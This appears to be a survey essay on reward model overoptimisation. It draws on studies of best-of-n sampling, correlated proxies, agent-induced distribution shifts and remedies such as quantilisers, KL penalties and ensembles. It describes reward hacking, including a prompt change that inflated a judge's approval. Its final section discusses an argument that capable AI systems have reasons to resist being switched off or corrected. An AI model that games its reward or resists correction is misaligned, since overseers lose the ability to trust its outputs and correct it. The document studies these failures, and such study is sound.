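Most of the evidence comes from reward models. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people pick the better one in each pair, and train a model to predict their choices. They then optimise a language model against the predicted scores. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

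Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising a language model against a proxy affects the quality of its answers. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of those pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

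They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which compares the probabilities of answers before and after:

KL = sum over all answers y of π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If a model used to give an answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

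Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, R, first rose and then fell as the divergence grew, even though the proxy score kept rising. This is *overoptimisation*. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2 (4 nats) and returns to zero at d = 4 (16 nats). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after looking at samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Gold scores rose higher and declined less when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons.

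The researchers expected the decline, which β describes, to come mostly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution (extremal Goodhart). For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They could rule out normally distributed, independent noise as the whole explanation, because such noise never makes the gold score fall. But they measured only the decline, not whether the bad answers were unlike those in the training data.

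Later experiments found the same pattern in training methods that use human preferences to adjust a language model directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The experiments measured quality by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the new answers.

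Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a proxy trained on a given amount of data can be optimised before the gold score starts to fall. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they looked for the number of samples, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. The gain at this peak grew in line with √(log M). The fit was very close, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. This growth is slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

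Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. The quality of every answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so comparing some answers reveals nothing about the others. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m such draws is typically no more than about σ√(2 log m) above average. This leads to a limit on the improvement in true quality:

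gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the second term, the limit stops rising because the comparisons contain no more usable information. This supports the idea that proxies stop helping where people have not checked them. But the limit levels off instead of falling, so the model explains why the gains end, not why further optimisation does harm.

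### Proxies that correlate under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build the shift account into their definitions. They start from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that fully optimises it achieves less true reward than the base policy.

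Their main example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary driving, high average speed goes with short journeys. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar drop in all five of their environments (higher numbers are better):

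| Environment | Weakness of the proxy | True reward of the base policy | After optimising the proxy | After optimising the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Measures average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
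| Chatbot | Uses a smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

For the chatbot, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The researchers did not train on it because they found that enough optimisation pressure could exploit it too.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the failures by distribution shift, since human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp. They also prove that limiting the shift limits the harm. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

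true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The term χ² (chi-squared divergence) also measures distance from the base policy, but it grows faster than KL when rare situations become common. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9, the true reward is certain to improve as long as χ² is below 5.3. Making something that used to happen 16% of the time happen every time raises χ² almost to that limit. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3.

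The theorem applies only to policies that do things the base policy sometimes does. It therefore does not cover wholly new situations, and the harm it allows for comes from situations that were already possible becoming more frequent. This is a weaker claim than that proxies fail because optimisation leads to unfamiliar situations.

In the insulin simulation, one of the policies gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the small differences added up, and the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. This shows that a system that acts repeatedly can move far from ordinary conditions even when none of its individual actions is unusual.

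### Shifts that come from acting

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the world, but an agent that acts can change the conditions its success depends on. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes two experiments with such *agent-induced shifts*. In the first, an agent in a small grid earned a reward for every tree it cut down. New trees grew faster when more trees were standing, so the best long-term plan was to cut down few trees when they were scarce. The agent learned continuously, in a forest that was never reset.

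At first the agent moved at random and rarely felled anything, so there were usually ten trees. Better felling then always meant more reward, and "fell trees as fast as possible" was a good proxy for "fell trees sustainably". As the agent became skilled, it completely cleared most of the 256 copies of the forest, and a long period with almost no reward followed. It eventually learned to leave the last few trees alone, after which six to nine were usually standing. When the researchers ran a version in which an empty forest could not regrow, the agent drove the trees extinct.

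The rules of the forest never changed. The agent's own skill created the scarcity in which the proxy failed, as the shift account predicts. But describing the cause only as changed conditions would leave out the agent's role in changing them. If someone replanted the forest and put the same agent back in charge, the agent would soon empty it again.

In the second experiment, the agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing, but each shield destroyed one monster that ran into the agent and was then used up. The researchers trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters in that time, yet it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced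 periods without monsters, and it stopped seeking out shields once the monsters were gone.

By collecting shields, the agent had removed the only reason for having them. It caused this shift by pursuing the proxy, but the researchers also contributed by making the episodes long enough for the failure to appear.

People also respond to systems that make predictions about them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the word *performativity* for cases in which a model changes its environment and so changes the data it later receives. The standard example is a recommendation system that alters what its users like. Training in ordinary machine learning searches for the lowest point on a fixed error landscape, but performativity changes that landscape during the search. Research on *performative prediction* studies the effects of retraining a model on data it has influenced.

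A system can shift the distribution it predicts even when nobody is maximising the prediction, so an agent-induced shift is not the same as optimisation pressure on a proxy. For example, a lender might have borrowers of whom 10% would default at the normal interest rate. It charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point it predicts adds half a point to the actual default rate. It predicts 10% and sees 15%. It retrains on the new data, predicts 15% and sees 17.5%. After many rounds, the prediction and the outcome meet at 20%. The model is now perfectly accurate about conditions it helped to create, but twice as many borrowers default as would have at the normal interest rate.

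The *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is a similar argument about economic policy. A relation that economists estimate under one policy may not hold under another, because people may behave differently. Suppose unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expect, and that people have long expected 2%. Unemployment will then have been lower in years with higher inflation. A government that relies on this pattern might raise inflation to 6% permanently. Unemployment falls by two points at first, but it returns to its old level once employers and workers expect 6% and allow for it in prices and wages. The relation can break in this way without anyone cheating or gaming a measure, because sensible planning is enough to change how people behave.

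### An error that was there from the start

The shift account covers every failure under pressure only if the proxy is reliable in familiar cases, which it may not be. Suppose a language model is asked for proofs, and 1% of its answers are confident arguments with a hidden gap. The reward model gives every one of these the top score of 1, though their quality is 0. The quality of the other 99% is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly.

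The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one flawed answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Whenever there is one, it wins. The average quality of the winner is 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1):

| Answers sampled | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average quality of the winner | KL divergence at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0 nats |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 | 1.4 nats |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 | 3.6 nats |
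| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 5.9 nats |

Quality rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even though none of these answers is of a new kind. If the reward model had learned from 90,000 pairs of answers, about 1,800 of those 180,000 answers would have contained the flaw. This pattern is therefore not evidence that the proxy's errors lie outside its training data.

A reward model could easily keep such an error despite training on many examples, because the people who compared the answers may also have missed the difference between them, or because the model may be unable to represent it. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. That part of their account doesn't require unfamiliar outputs.

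Ordinary tests would not detect the problem either. In this example, the score has a correlation of 0.94 with quality, and the reward model picks the better answer in 98% of random pairs. Researchers call this an *error-regret mismatch*. The proxy's average error is low, but optimising it leads to high regret, which here means a large shortfall from the best answer.

Low average error on the training distribution limits the harm from optimisation if no answer is too rare. Let ε be the average size of the proxy's error on that distribution, and q the probability of the rarest answer. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then has a regret of at most ε/q. To go wrong, the proxy must overrate the chosen answer or underrate the best one, and if both answers are reasonably common, a large error on either would raise the average noticeably. With ten equally likely answers and an average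 error of 0.01, the regret can't exceed 0.1. Language models can write far more than a million different answers, but even with a million equally likely ones, the same error gives a limit of 10,000, which rules nothing out if quality runs from 0 to 1.

Better data don't automatically solve this. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, for simple kinds of reward, a reward model fitted to comparisons converges on the true one as data accumulate, yet a policy that treats the fitted scores as accurate can still fail. A policy that is pessimistic about uncertain answers succeeds if the data cover the right cases.

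Defenders of the shift account can call the rise in flawed answers from 1% to 63% of the output a distribution shift, but in that sense every act of selection is one, including the employer's harmless choice of high scorers on a noisy test. A shift of this kind happens whether the proxy succeeds or fails, so it doesn't explain either outcome. The account is more interesting if it claims that the proxy fails because the new cases are unfamiliar, but that doesn't fit this example. The reward model is exactly as wrong about flawed answers as it was before optimisation, and a detector for unfamiliar answers would flag none of them.

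### Distance and damage

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that KL divergence from the reference conditions cannot by itself rank how vulnerable different methods are, as it could if errors always grew with distance. The paper is a single-author preprint and reports no new experiments with language models, but its central argument is arithmetic that readers can check.

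In a simple example, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but a proxy wrongly scores the second 1 and the others 0. One method changes the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, a shift of 0.28 nats. The proxy now overrates the method's output by 0.15 on average, down from one third at the start. Another method changes the probabilities to 33%, 40% and 27%, a shift of only 0.013 nats, but the proxy overrates its output by 0.40 on average. The second method's shift was about twenty times smaller, yet it exploited the error more because it moved probability towards the overrated output, while the first method moved probability away from it.

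Nothing gets worse in that example, because all three outputs are worthless. Wahi gives another example with five outputs, in which the proxy gives its highest score to a worthless output that makes up half of all samples. Best-of-n sampling does harm there even at n = 2, lowering the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. But this proxy has a correlation of −0.43 with the true reward before any optimisation, so nobody who had checked it would have adopted it.

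The example with flawed proofs illustrates Wahi's point with a more believable proxy. If 10% of the answers are flawed instead of 1%, the score still has a correlation of 0.54 with quality, which is high enough for many people to use it. But best-of-10 sampling now lowers average quality from 0.45 to 0.32. In the 1% version, the same method with the same 1.4-nat limit on distance raised average quality from 0.50 to 0.82, close to its maximum. The distance therefore doesn't predict whether optimisation will raise or lower quality.

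Distance puts an upper limit on the damage. Wahi notes that if the proxy's error always lies within a range of width W, the average overestimate can grow by at most W × √(KL/2). This limit is often too loose to be much use. With two samples in the 1% example, the limit is 0.31, while the actual growth is 0.01. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds W. An error may also be harmless at any distance, as when a proxy overrates every option by the same amount and so still ranks them all correctly.

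Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement or harm. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting the proxy score or the gold score. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

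### Who moved the distribution, and where does the error lie?

Much of the dispute disappears if we separate two questions that the word "shift" runs together. One is who or what changed the mix of cases. The other is whether the proxy's error concerns cases that were present in the reference conditions. Each answer to one can go with either answer to the other:

| | The error lies inside the reference conditions | The error lies outside them |
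|---|---|---|
| **Outside events moved the distribution** | A scan reader that relies on chest drains goes to a clinic where most patients are still untreated | Ventilators produce patients with a heartbeat but no brain function |
| **The optimiser moved the distribution** | Best-of-100 sampling returns a type of flawed proof that was always 1% of the output | Autonomous cars block the on-ramps to raise average speed |

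The scan reader belongs in the left-hand column if its training images included some patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. It would have missed these patients from the beginning, but there were too few of them to lower its measured accuracy much. A new clinic makes them common, just as best-of-100 sampling makes flawed proofs common. The proxy is equally wrong in both cases, and only the source of the change differs. For the ventilators and the on-ramps, by contrast, checking the old cases more carefully would have revealed little, because there were hardly any to check.

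Whether optimisation causes failure only through a distribution shift therefore depends on what counts as a shift. Optimisation that changes anything changes the mix of cases. But it can cause failure without leading to unfamiliar cases, by favouring familiar ones where the proxy's error was already visible.

Whether an answer is inside or outside the training distribution is a matter of degree, and it depends on how many similar answers people have checked. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on answers from the original language model, and best-of-n sampling can only return answers that this model might have given anyway, so no answer was strictly outside. But if the 180,000 answers in the training pairs were all different, only about 180 of them would have been in the top thousandth by proxy score, and about three in the top 60,000th. Three examples are too few to reveal much about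 a region. With ten times as many comparisons, there would have been about thirty. Their explanation of the decline may well be right in the weaker sense that the proxy was unreliable where it had little training data.

Who moved the distribution can also have a mixed answer, as it did in the grid with monsters. A recent experiment on legal questions is mixed in the other respect. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions about law. The reward depended on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, but not on whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped answering in the required form, and the share of responses in that form fell from 90% to 10.9%. When it did answer in that form, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before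 training, though the later figure is based on only about 35 answers.

The reward always ignored correctness, so strictly speaking it never tracked the goal, and it is doubtful whether anything broke. Another fault appeared only after training had changed the model's responses. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, but a limit of 256 tokens, or word fragments, cut every response off before that. The untrained model wrote 107 words on average, so its final line, "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", usually fitted. The trained model filled the available space, leaving no room for that line. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell how much of the collapse comes from this crowding out and how much from a learned habit of not committing to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would separate the two, but they leave that to future work.

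## How can one tell which cause broke a proxy, and which remedy fits?

To find out what broke a proxy, people need a measure of the goal that is independent of the proxy. The employer with the hiring test can wait a year and see how well her recruits do the job. Developers can pay experts to judge a few hundred of a language model's answers. These measures are slow and expensive, which is why people use proxies, but a diagnosis takes far fewer measurements than everyday use would.

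The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the optimisation pressure or only the conditions. When an experiment isn't possible, people can look for cases that nobody optimised, or compare the date the proxy failed with the date it became a target.

### Hold the conditions fixed and vary the pressure

Suppose the employer ranks one year's applicants by test score and hires some at random from the top half, some from the top tenth and some from the top hundredth. All the recruits come from the same pool and sat the same test, so conditions are the same for each group. If the recruits from the top hundredth do the job worse than those from the top tenth, optimisation pressure alone is enough to do harm.

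Developers can easily run this test on a language model with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged. They sample 1,000 answers to a prompt and select the highest-scoring one from the first 10, from the first 100 and from all 1,000. Experts then judge the three selected answers, and the developers repeat this for many prompts.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether training pressure would break a proxy. Their proxy was a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer to a maths problem is correct, made without seeing the answer key. They trained a small language model to raise that estimate, and checked every answer against the key but did not use the results in training. The gap between the judge's estimates and the true results stayed stable over 100 training steps, so they saw no sign that pressure was breaking the proxy. Accuracy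 on 500 separate problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as when they trained on the answer key itself (76.9%). Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so most of the gain came from the judge's estimates. However, the judge is their own company's model, and a longer run might still have broken the proxy.

Any such test has the same limitation, because a proxy that survives moderate pressure may fail under more. Strict selection also leaves few cases to measure, so the result for the top hundredth will be the least certain. The extra pressure may also change the conditions. Applicants who hear about a stricter cut-off may start to drill old papers, and an agent that acts on its surroundings may change them, as the tree-cutting agent emptied its forest. The test then measures the total effect of the extra pressure, including those changes. That total is the right basis for deciding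 whether to relax the pressure, but it doesn't show how the pressure caused the damage.

### Hold the pressure fixed and vary the conditions

The employer can also compare old and new applicants while being equally selective with both. Admitting the same share of each group, or testing everyone and selecting nobody, is safer than keeping the same pass mark. If the new applicants score ten points lower on average, the old pass mark might admit only the top tenth of them instead of the top half, which would increase the optimisation pressure.

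Researchers have tested reward models without using them to select responses, by checking how often a model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In an early example, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues took a reward model that had learned to judge English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Nobody optimised the responses against the reward model, so optimisation pressure can't explain the losses, although machine translation errors may explain some of them.

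Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made smaller changes, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or putting spaces around punctuation. In the original maths problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Wu and colleagues designed the changes by hand, without reference to any particular reward model, and expect that searching for changes that fool a particular model would do more damage.

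New cases may also be harder than the old ones for any proxy. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, provide the data to correct for this. They trained reward models on different collections of human preferences about helpful answers and tested each model on the others' collections. The table shows the accuracy of two models of the same size, both trained on the collections' own labels:

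| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% |

The shift lowers accuracy by about the same amount in both directions. In each column, the model trained on the other collection scores about 12 points lower than the one trained on the collection being tested. Across the rows, the first model loses 18.4 points on the other collection and the second loses only 4.9, but this difference reflects how hard the tests are, not how robust the models are. Anthropic Helpful is harder even for the model trained on it. Le and colleagues note that the collections differ in prompts, answer styles and labelling rules all at once, so the 12 points can't be assigned to any one of these.

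A test of changed conditions can also measure optimisation pressure by accident. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes *prompt shift*, in which the questions change, from *response shift*, in which the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different source. Response shift can occur because training is updating the model that writes the answers, so testing a reward model on an optimised model's answers partly measures the effect of optimisation. LeVine and colleagues found that reward models perform worse with changed responses than with changed prompts, which is concerning because optimisation changes the responses. This is only a hint, though, because their test used translation into French, which is not much like optimisation.

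### Look at cases that nobody optimised

Some people join the firm without taking the test, for instance when the firm buys a competitor. If the employer tests them now and their scores match the quality of their work, the test still works for people who had no reason to prepare and weren't selected by score. This suggests that pressure is the problem. If their scores don't match their work either, conditions have probably changed. Goodhart's comparison of money-demand equations in the 1970s is a check of this kind, and it showed signs of both causes.

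The comparison can mislead in both directions. The competitor's staff may have drilled for similar tests elsewhere, in which case pressure has affected them too, or they may do a slightly different job. Even if they look fine, the check may have missed a rare error. In the earlier example of a reward model that gives top marks to flawed proofs, only one unoptimised answer in a hundred had the flaw. An expert who checked 50 unoptimised answers would have a 61% chance of finding no flawed ones, even though most answers chosen by best-of-100 sampling have the flaw.

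### Compare the dates

Pressure on a proxy can't explain a failure that happened before anyone had a reason to raise the proxy. That reason begins when people first expect the proxy to count. If the employer announces in spring that test scores will decide hiring from autumn, applicants may start drilling in spring.

A failure that follows the adoption of a target is weaker evidence of optimisation pressure. People need time to learn how to game a measure, so the failure may come years later, when much else has changed. Organisations also tend to adopt targets during crises or reforms, which change conditions too. In Britain in 1971, direct controls on lending ended at about the time the Bank of England began to rely on broad money, so the dates can't separate the two causes. Irish GDP is a clearer case. Its jump in 2015 coincided with the end of the "Double Irish" tax arrangement, and politicians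 had cared about growth for decades without such a break.

### When both causes act together

The two experiments are most informative when someone runs them together and measures the goal under all four combinations. The scores in this table are invented:

| | Weak pressure | Strong pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Old conditions** | 70 | 60 |
| **New conditions** | 50 | 10 |

Strong pressure alone costs 10 points and new conditions alone cost 20. If the two costs simply added up, the score with both would be 40. It is 10, so both together cost 60 points, and 30 of those are an *interaction*:

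interaction = 60 − (10 + 20) = 30

The 30 points can't be attributed to either cause alone, because they appear only when both are present. For example, the new applicants may include a few people who have memorised the test. They hardly matter when the employer hires the top half, but they could make up most of the top hundredth. Under the old conditions, no applicants had memorised the test, so strict selection didn't cause this problem.

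Without the full table, people will tend to blame whichever change came last. If the employer became choosier first, the score fell from 70 to 60, then to 10 when conditions changed, so the change in conditions seems to account for 50 points. If conditions changed first, the score fell from 70 to 50, then to 10 when the employer became choosier, so pressure seems to account for 40. This is a further weakness of comparing dates, because the two orders end at the same score but suggest different main causes.

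The interaction also affects the choice of remedy. Starting from 10, relaxing the pressure gains 40 points, and making the proxy work as well in the new conditions as it did in the old ones gains 50. Either remedy removes the whole interaction, so someone who knows only the separate losses of 10 from pressure and 20 from changed conditions would greatly underestimate both gains.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring either cause alone. If each score in the table has a standard error of 5 points, the standard error is about 7 points for the effect of pressure in one set of conditions and 10 points for the interaction. An interaction of 30 points would be distinguishable from noise, but one of 10 points would not.

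None of the studies above crosses pressure with conditions in this way. LeVine and colleagues' results form a two-by-two table, but both factors are changes in conditions. Changing the prompts cost 2.0 points, changing the responses 6.6 and changing both 7.9, so there was hardly any interaction. Some other studies come closer. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports best-of-n sampling results for several language models and several sets of problems. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) trains image generators to raise one reward, scores their images with other rewards, and repeats the comparison on prompts not used in training. But these studies were designed to compare reward models and training methods, not to divide a loss between pressure, conditions and their interaction. The usual size of that interaction therefore remains an open question.

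### Remedies for changed conditions

If conditions have changed, people first have to notice it. LeVine and colleagues tried a monitor that uses only the scores r₀ and r₁ that a reward model gives to a pair of responses:

unfamiliarity = −log(e^r₀ + e^r₁)

The pair looks unfamiliar if both scores are low. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated responses, the monitor ranked the translated pair as less familiar 73% of the time. The figure was 63% for translated prompts and 77% when both were translated. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a monitor like this might show that a large batch of cases has changed, but it can't reliably identify individual changed cases. It also can't detect a change in what a given score means. To detect that, someone has to keep measuring the goal.

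The next step is to refit the proxy with data from the new conditions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained language models to summarise informal Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. They measured how often a judge model preferred a model's summary to one written by a person. One model trained only on Reddit posts won 36.1% of these comparisons on news. Adding news examples to its training raised this to 57.3%, and training on news summaries written by a larger model raised it to 83.4%.

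The last figure overstates how much the news data helped. The same training also raised the win rate on Reddit posts from 59.6% to 95.7%, so a large part of the gain came from a better teacher. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of text, which is a better measure of the shift, shrank from 23.5 points to 12.3. Karouzos and colleagues also found that training on synthetic examples made the model's summaries more alike.

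More varied training data can prepare a proxy for changes before they happen. Wu and colleagues tried adding paraphrases to the training data. They also tried *regularisation*, which here means penalising a reward model for giving different scores to an answer and its paraphrase. The table shows accuracy on a set of difficult conversations:

| Reward model | Original wording | Changed wording | Drop |
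|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points |
| With paraphrases added | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 points |
| Regularised | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 points |

Regularisation roughly halved the drop in accuracy from the original wording to the changed wording, but more than half of this reduction came from lower accuracy on the original wording. Accuracy on the changed wording rose by only 3.6 points, and by only half a point with added paraphrases. A smaller drop is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works, and accuracy under the new conditions matters more.

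### Remedies for pressure

If pressure broke the proxy, the most direct remedy is to apply less of it. A quantiliser does this by picking at random from the top share q of ordinary behaviour instead of taking the best. Any kind of mistake that has probability p in ordinary behaviour then has probability at most p/q under the quantiliser.

In the example with flawed proofs, a quantiliser that chooses from the top 10% returns a flawed answer 10% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100 sampling. The average quality of its answers is 0.86 instead of 0.36. But a quantiliser that chooses from the top 1% would return only flawed answers. The share q has to be well above the share of undetected mistakes, and nobody knows that second share exactly.

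Developers can also stop optimising early. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs, where the proxy gives its highest scores to two rare, low-quality ones. With best-of-n sampling, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at about n = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. The proxy score rises throughout, so developers need a separate measure of quality to tell when to stop.

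A *KL penalty* discourages optimisation from moving far from the original behaviour. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual form, in which the reward for an answer y becomes

reward(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

As before, π₀ is the original model and π the current one. If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β. In Wahi's example, a penalty with β of about 0.17 raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67, but one with β = 0.05 raises it only to 0.40. Choosing β well therefore requires a measure of the goal, as early stopping does.

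An *ensemble* combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. Suppose each reward model overlooks 30% of the flawed proofs. With one reward model, a sample of 100 answers has a 26% chance of containing an overlooked flaw. With three whose mistakes are independent, the chance that the sample contains a flaw all three overlook falls to 2.7%. If all three overlook the same proofs, the chance stays at 26%. Wahi warns that judges may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose what its members have in common.

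Many of these remedies need an independent measure of the goal, so that independence is worth protecting. Wahi describes a working system in which a change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge model accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The system was no more precise at its actual task, finding defects, and only the separate measure of precision revealed this. New test cases would not have helped if the same judge had scored them.

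A held-out measure also loses its independence if people repeatedly use it to choose between versions, because their choices gradually adapt to it. Wahi recommends keeping a final set of cases that nobody touches during development. Another safeguard is a *canary*, a test case with a deliberately wrong answer in the key. A system that gives that wrong answer may have found the key. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, suggests reading the examples with extreme rewards during training, because optimisation is heading towards them and averages can hide errors in them.

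Some forms of pressure need other remedies. If someone intervenes to raise the proxy, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends first checking that the proxy causes the goal. If adversaries are too clever for the measure to be kept secret from them, its only suggestion is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that they have no room to add anything of their own, though it stresses that this is not a good plan.

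### When the remedy doesn't match the cause

A penalty for leaving old behaviour relies on the old behaviour being good. Suppose the employer responds to disappointing results by hiring only people who resemble her past recruits. This might help if strict selection had been favouring people who drilled the test, but if the trade has adopted new machines, it keeps out the people who know how to use them. In the invented table, a penalty that removed all the extra pressure would raise the score from 10 to 50, but it could not recover the 20 points lost to the new conditions alone. Quantilisers have the same limitation, because they sample from ordinary behaviour.

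Staying close can fail even when conditions haven't changed. In Wahi's example of a proxy that overrates the most common output, no value of β gives a better result than not optimising.

Refitting has the opposite weakness. An employer who writes a new test because the old papers have leaked will soon find coaches selling the new papers. If she keeps the old test and refits her estimate of skill to recent results, she will learn that a high score now indicates less skill than it used to. Her estimates will then be right on average, but too low for applicants who earned their scores honestly. Wahi calls the longer process, in which people repair the evaluator and further optimisation responds to the repair, *co-adaptation*.

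Frequent refitting can still help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that periodically retrains the reward model as the language model changes, giving more weight to the old comparisons most relevant to the current answers. It did significantly better than the baselines at summarising and chatbot tasks. But reweighting the comparisons adds no new judgements, so the method can't correct mistakes shared by the people who made them.

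If neither experiment is possible, it makes sense to start with remedies that reduce the proxy's error, because they help whichever cause exposed it. For example, Wu and colleagues' regularised reward models worked better than a standard reward model when wording changed. The language model outputs chosen with them also beat those chosen with the standard model in up to 59% of comparisons. This is a modest improvement, since two equally good reward models would each win about half.

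### Does optimisation itself need a limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously*, by Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David, argues that general-purpose AI systems need a limit on optimisation whatever other remedies their developers use. The argument has four steps:

1. A trained system never satisfies its training objective exactly. The model can't represent the ideal solution perfectly, it learns from a limited sample, and training stops before finding the best version.
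2. The objective is itself only a proxy for what the developers want.
3. Under strong enough optimisation, this mismatch may make the system act against their wishes. They can't find the breaking point in advance, because that would require a formal statement of the goal.
4. A capable system that acts on its own has reasons to resist correction, since being switched off or changed would get in the way of almost any goal. Passing the breaking point may therefore be irreversible.

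The paper concludes that developers should stop optimising early enough to leave a safety margin, or limit a model's capacity so that it can't be optimised past a certain point.

The claim about the breaking point is too general, because developers may be able to estimate that point from smaller or similar systems. Gao and colleagues found that the constants in their overoptimisation curves change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the true score that optimisation would reach. The true score also peaked after about the same amount of optimisation for a larger language model as for a smaller one. But they could do this only because another reward model served as their true goal, and nobody has such a measure of what people want.

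The proposed limit is also hard to set, because nobody can tell whether a safety margin is large enough without knowing where the breaking point is. A limit can make failure less likely, but the argument doesn't show how much optimisation is acceptable. Lowering the limit also gives up some of the benefit that moderate optimisation would have brought.

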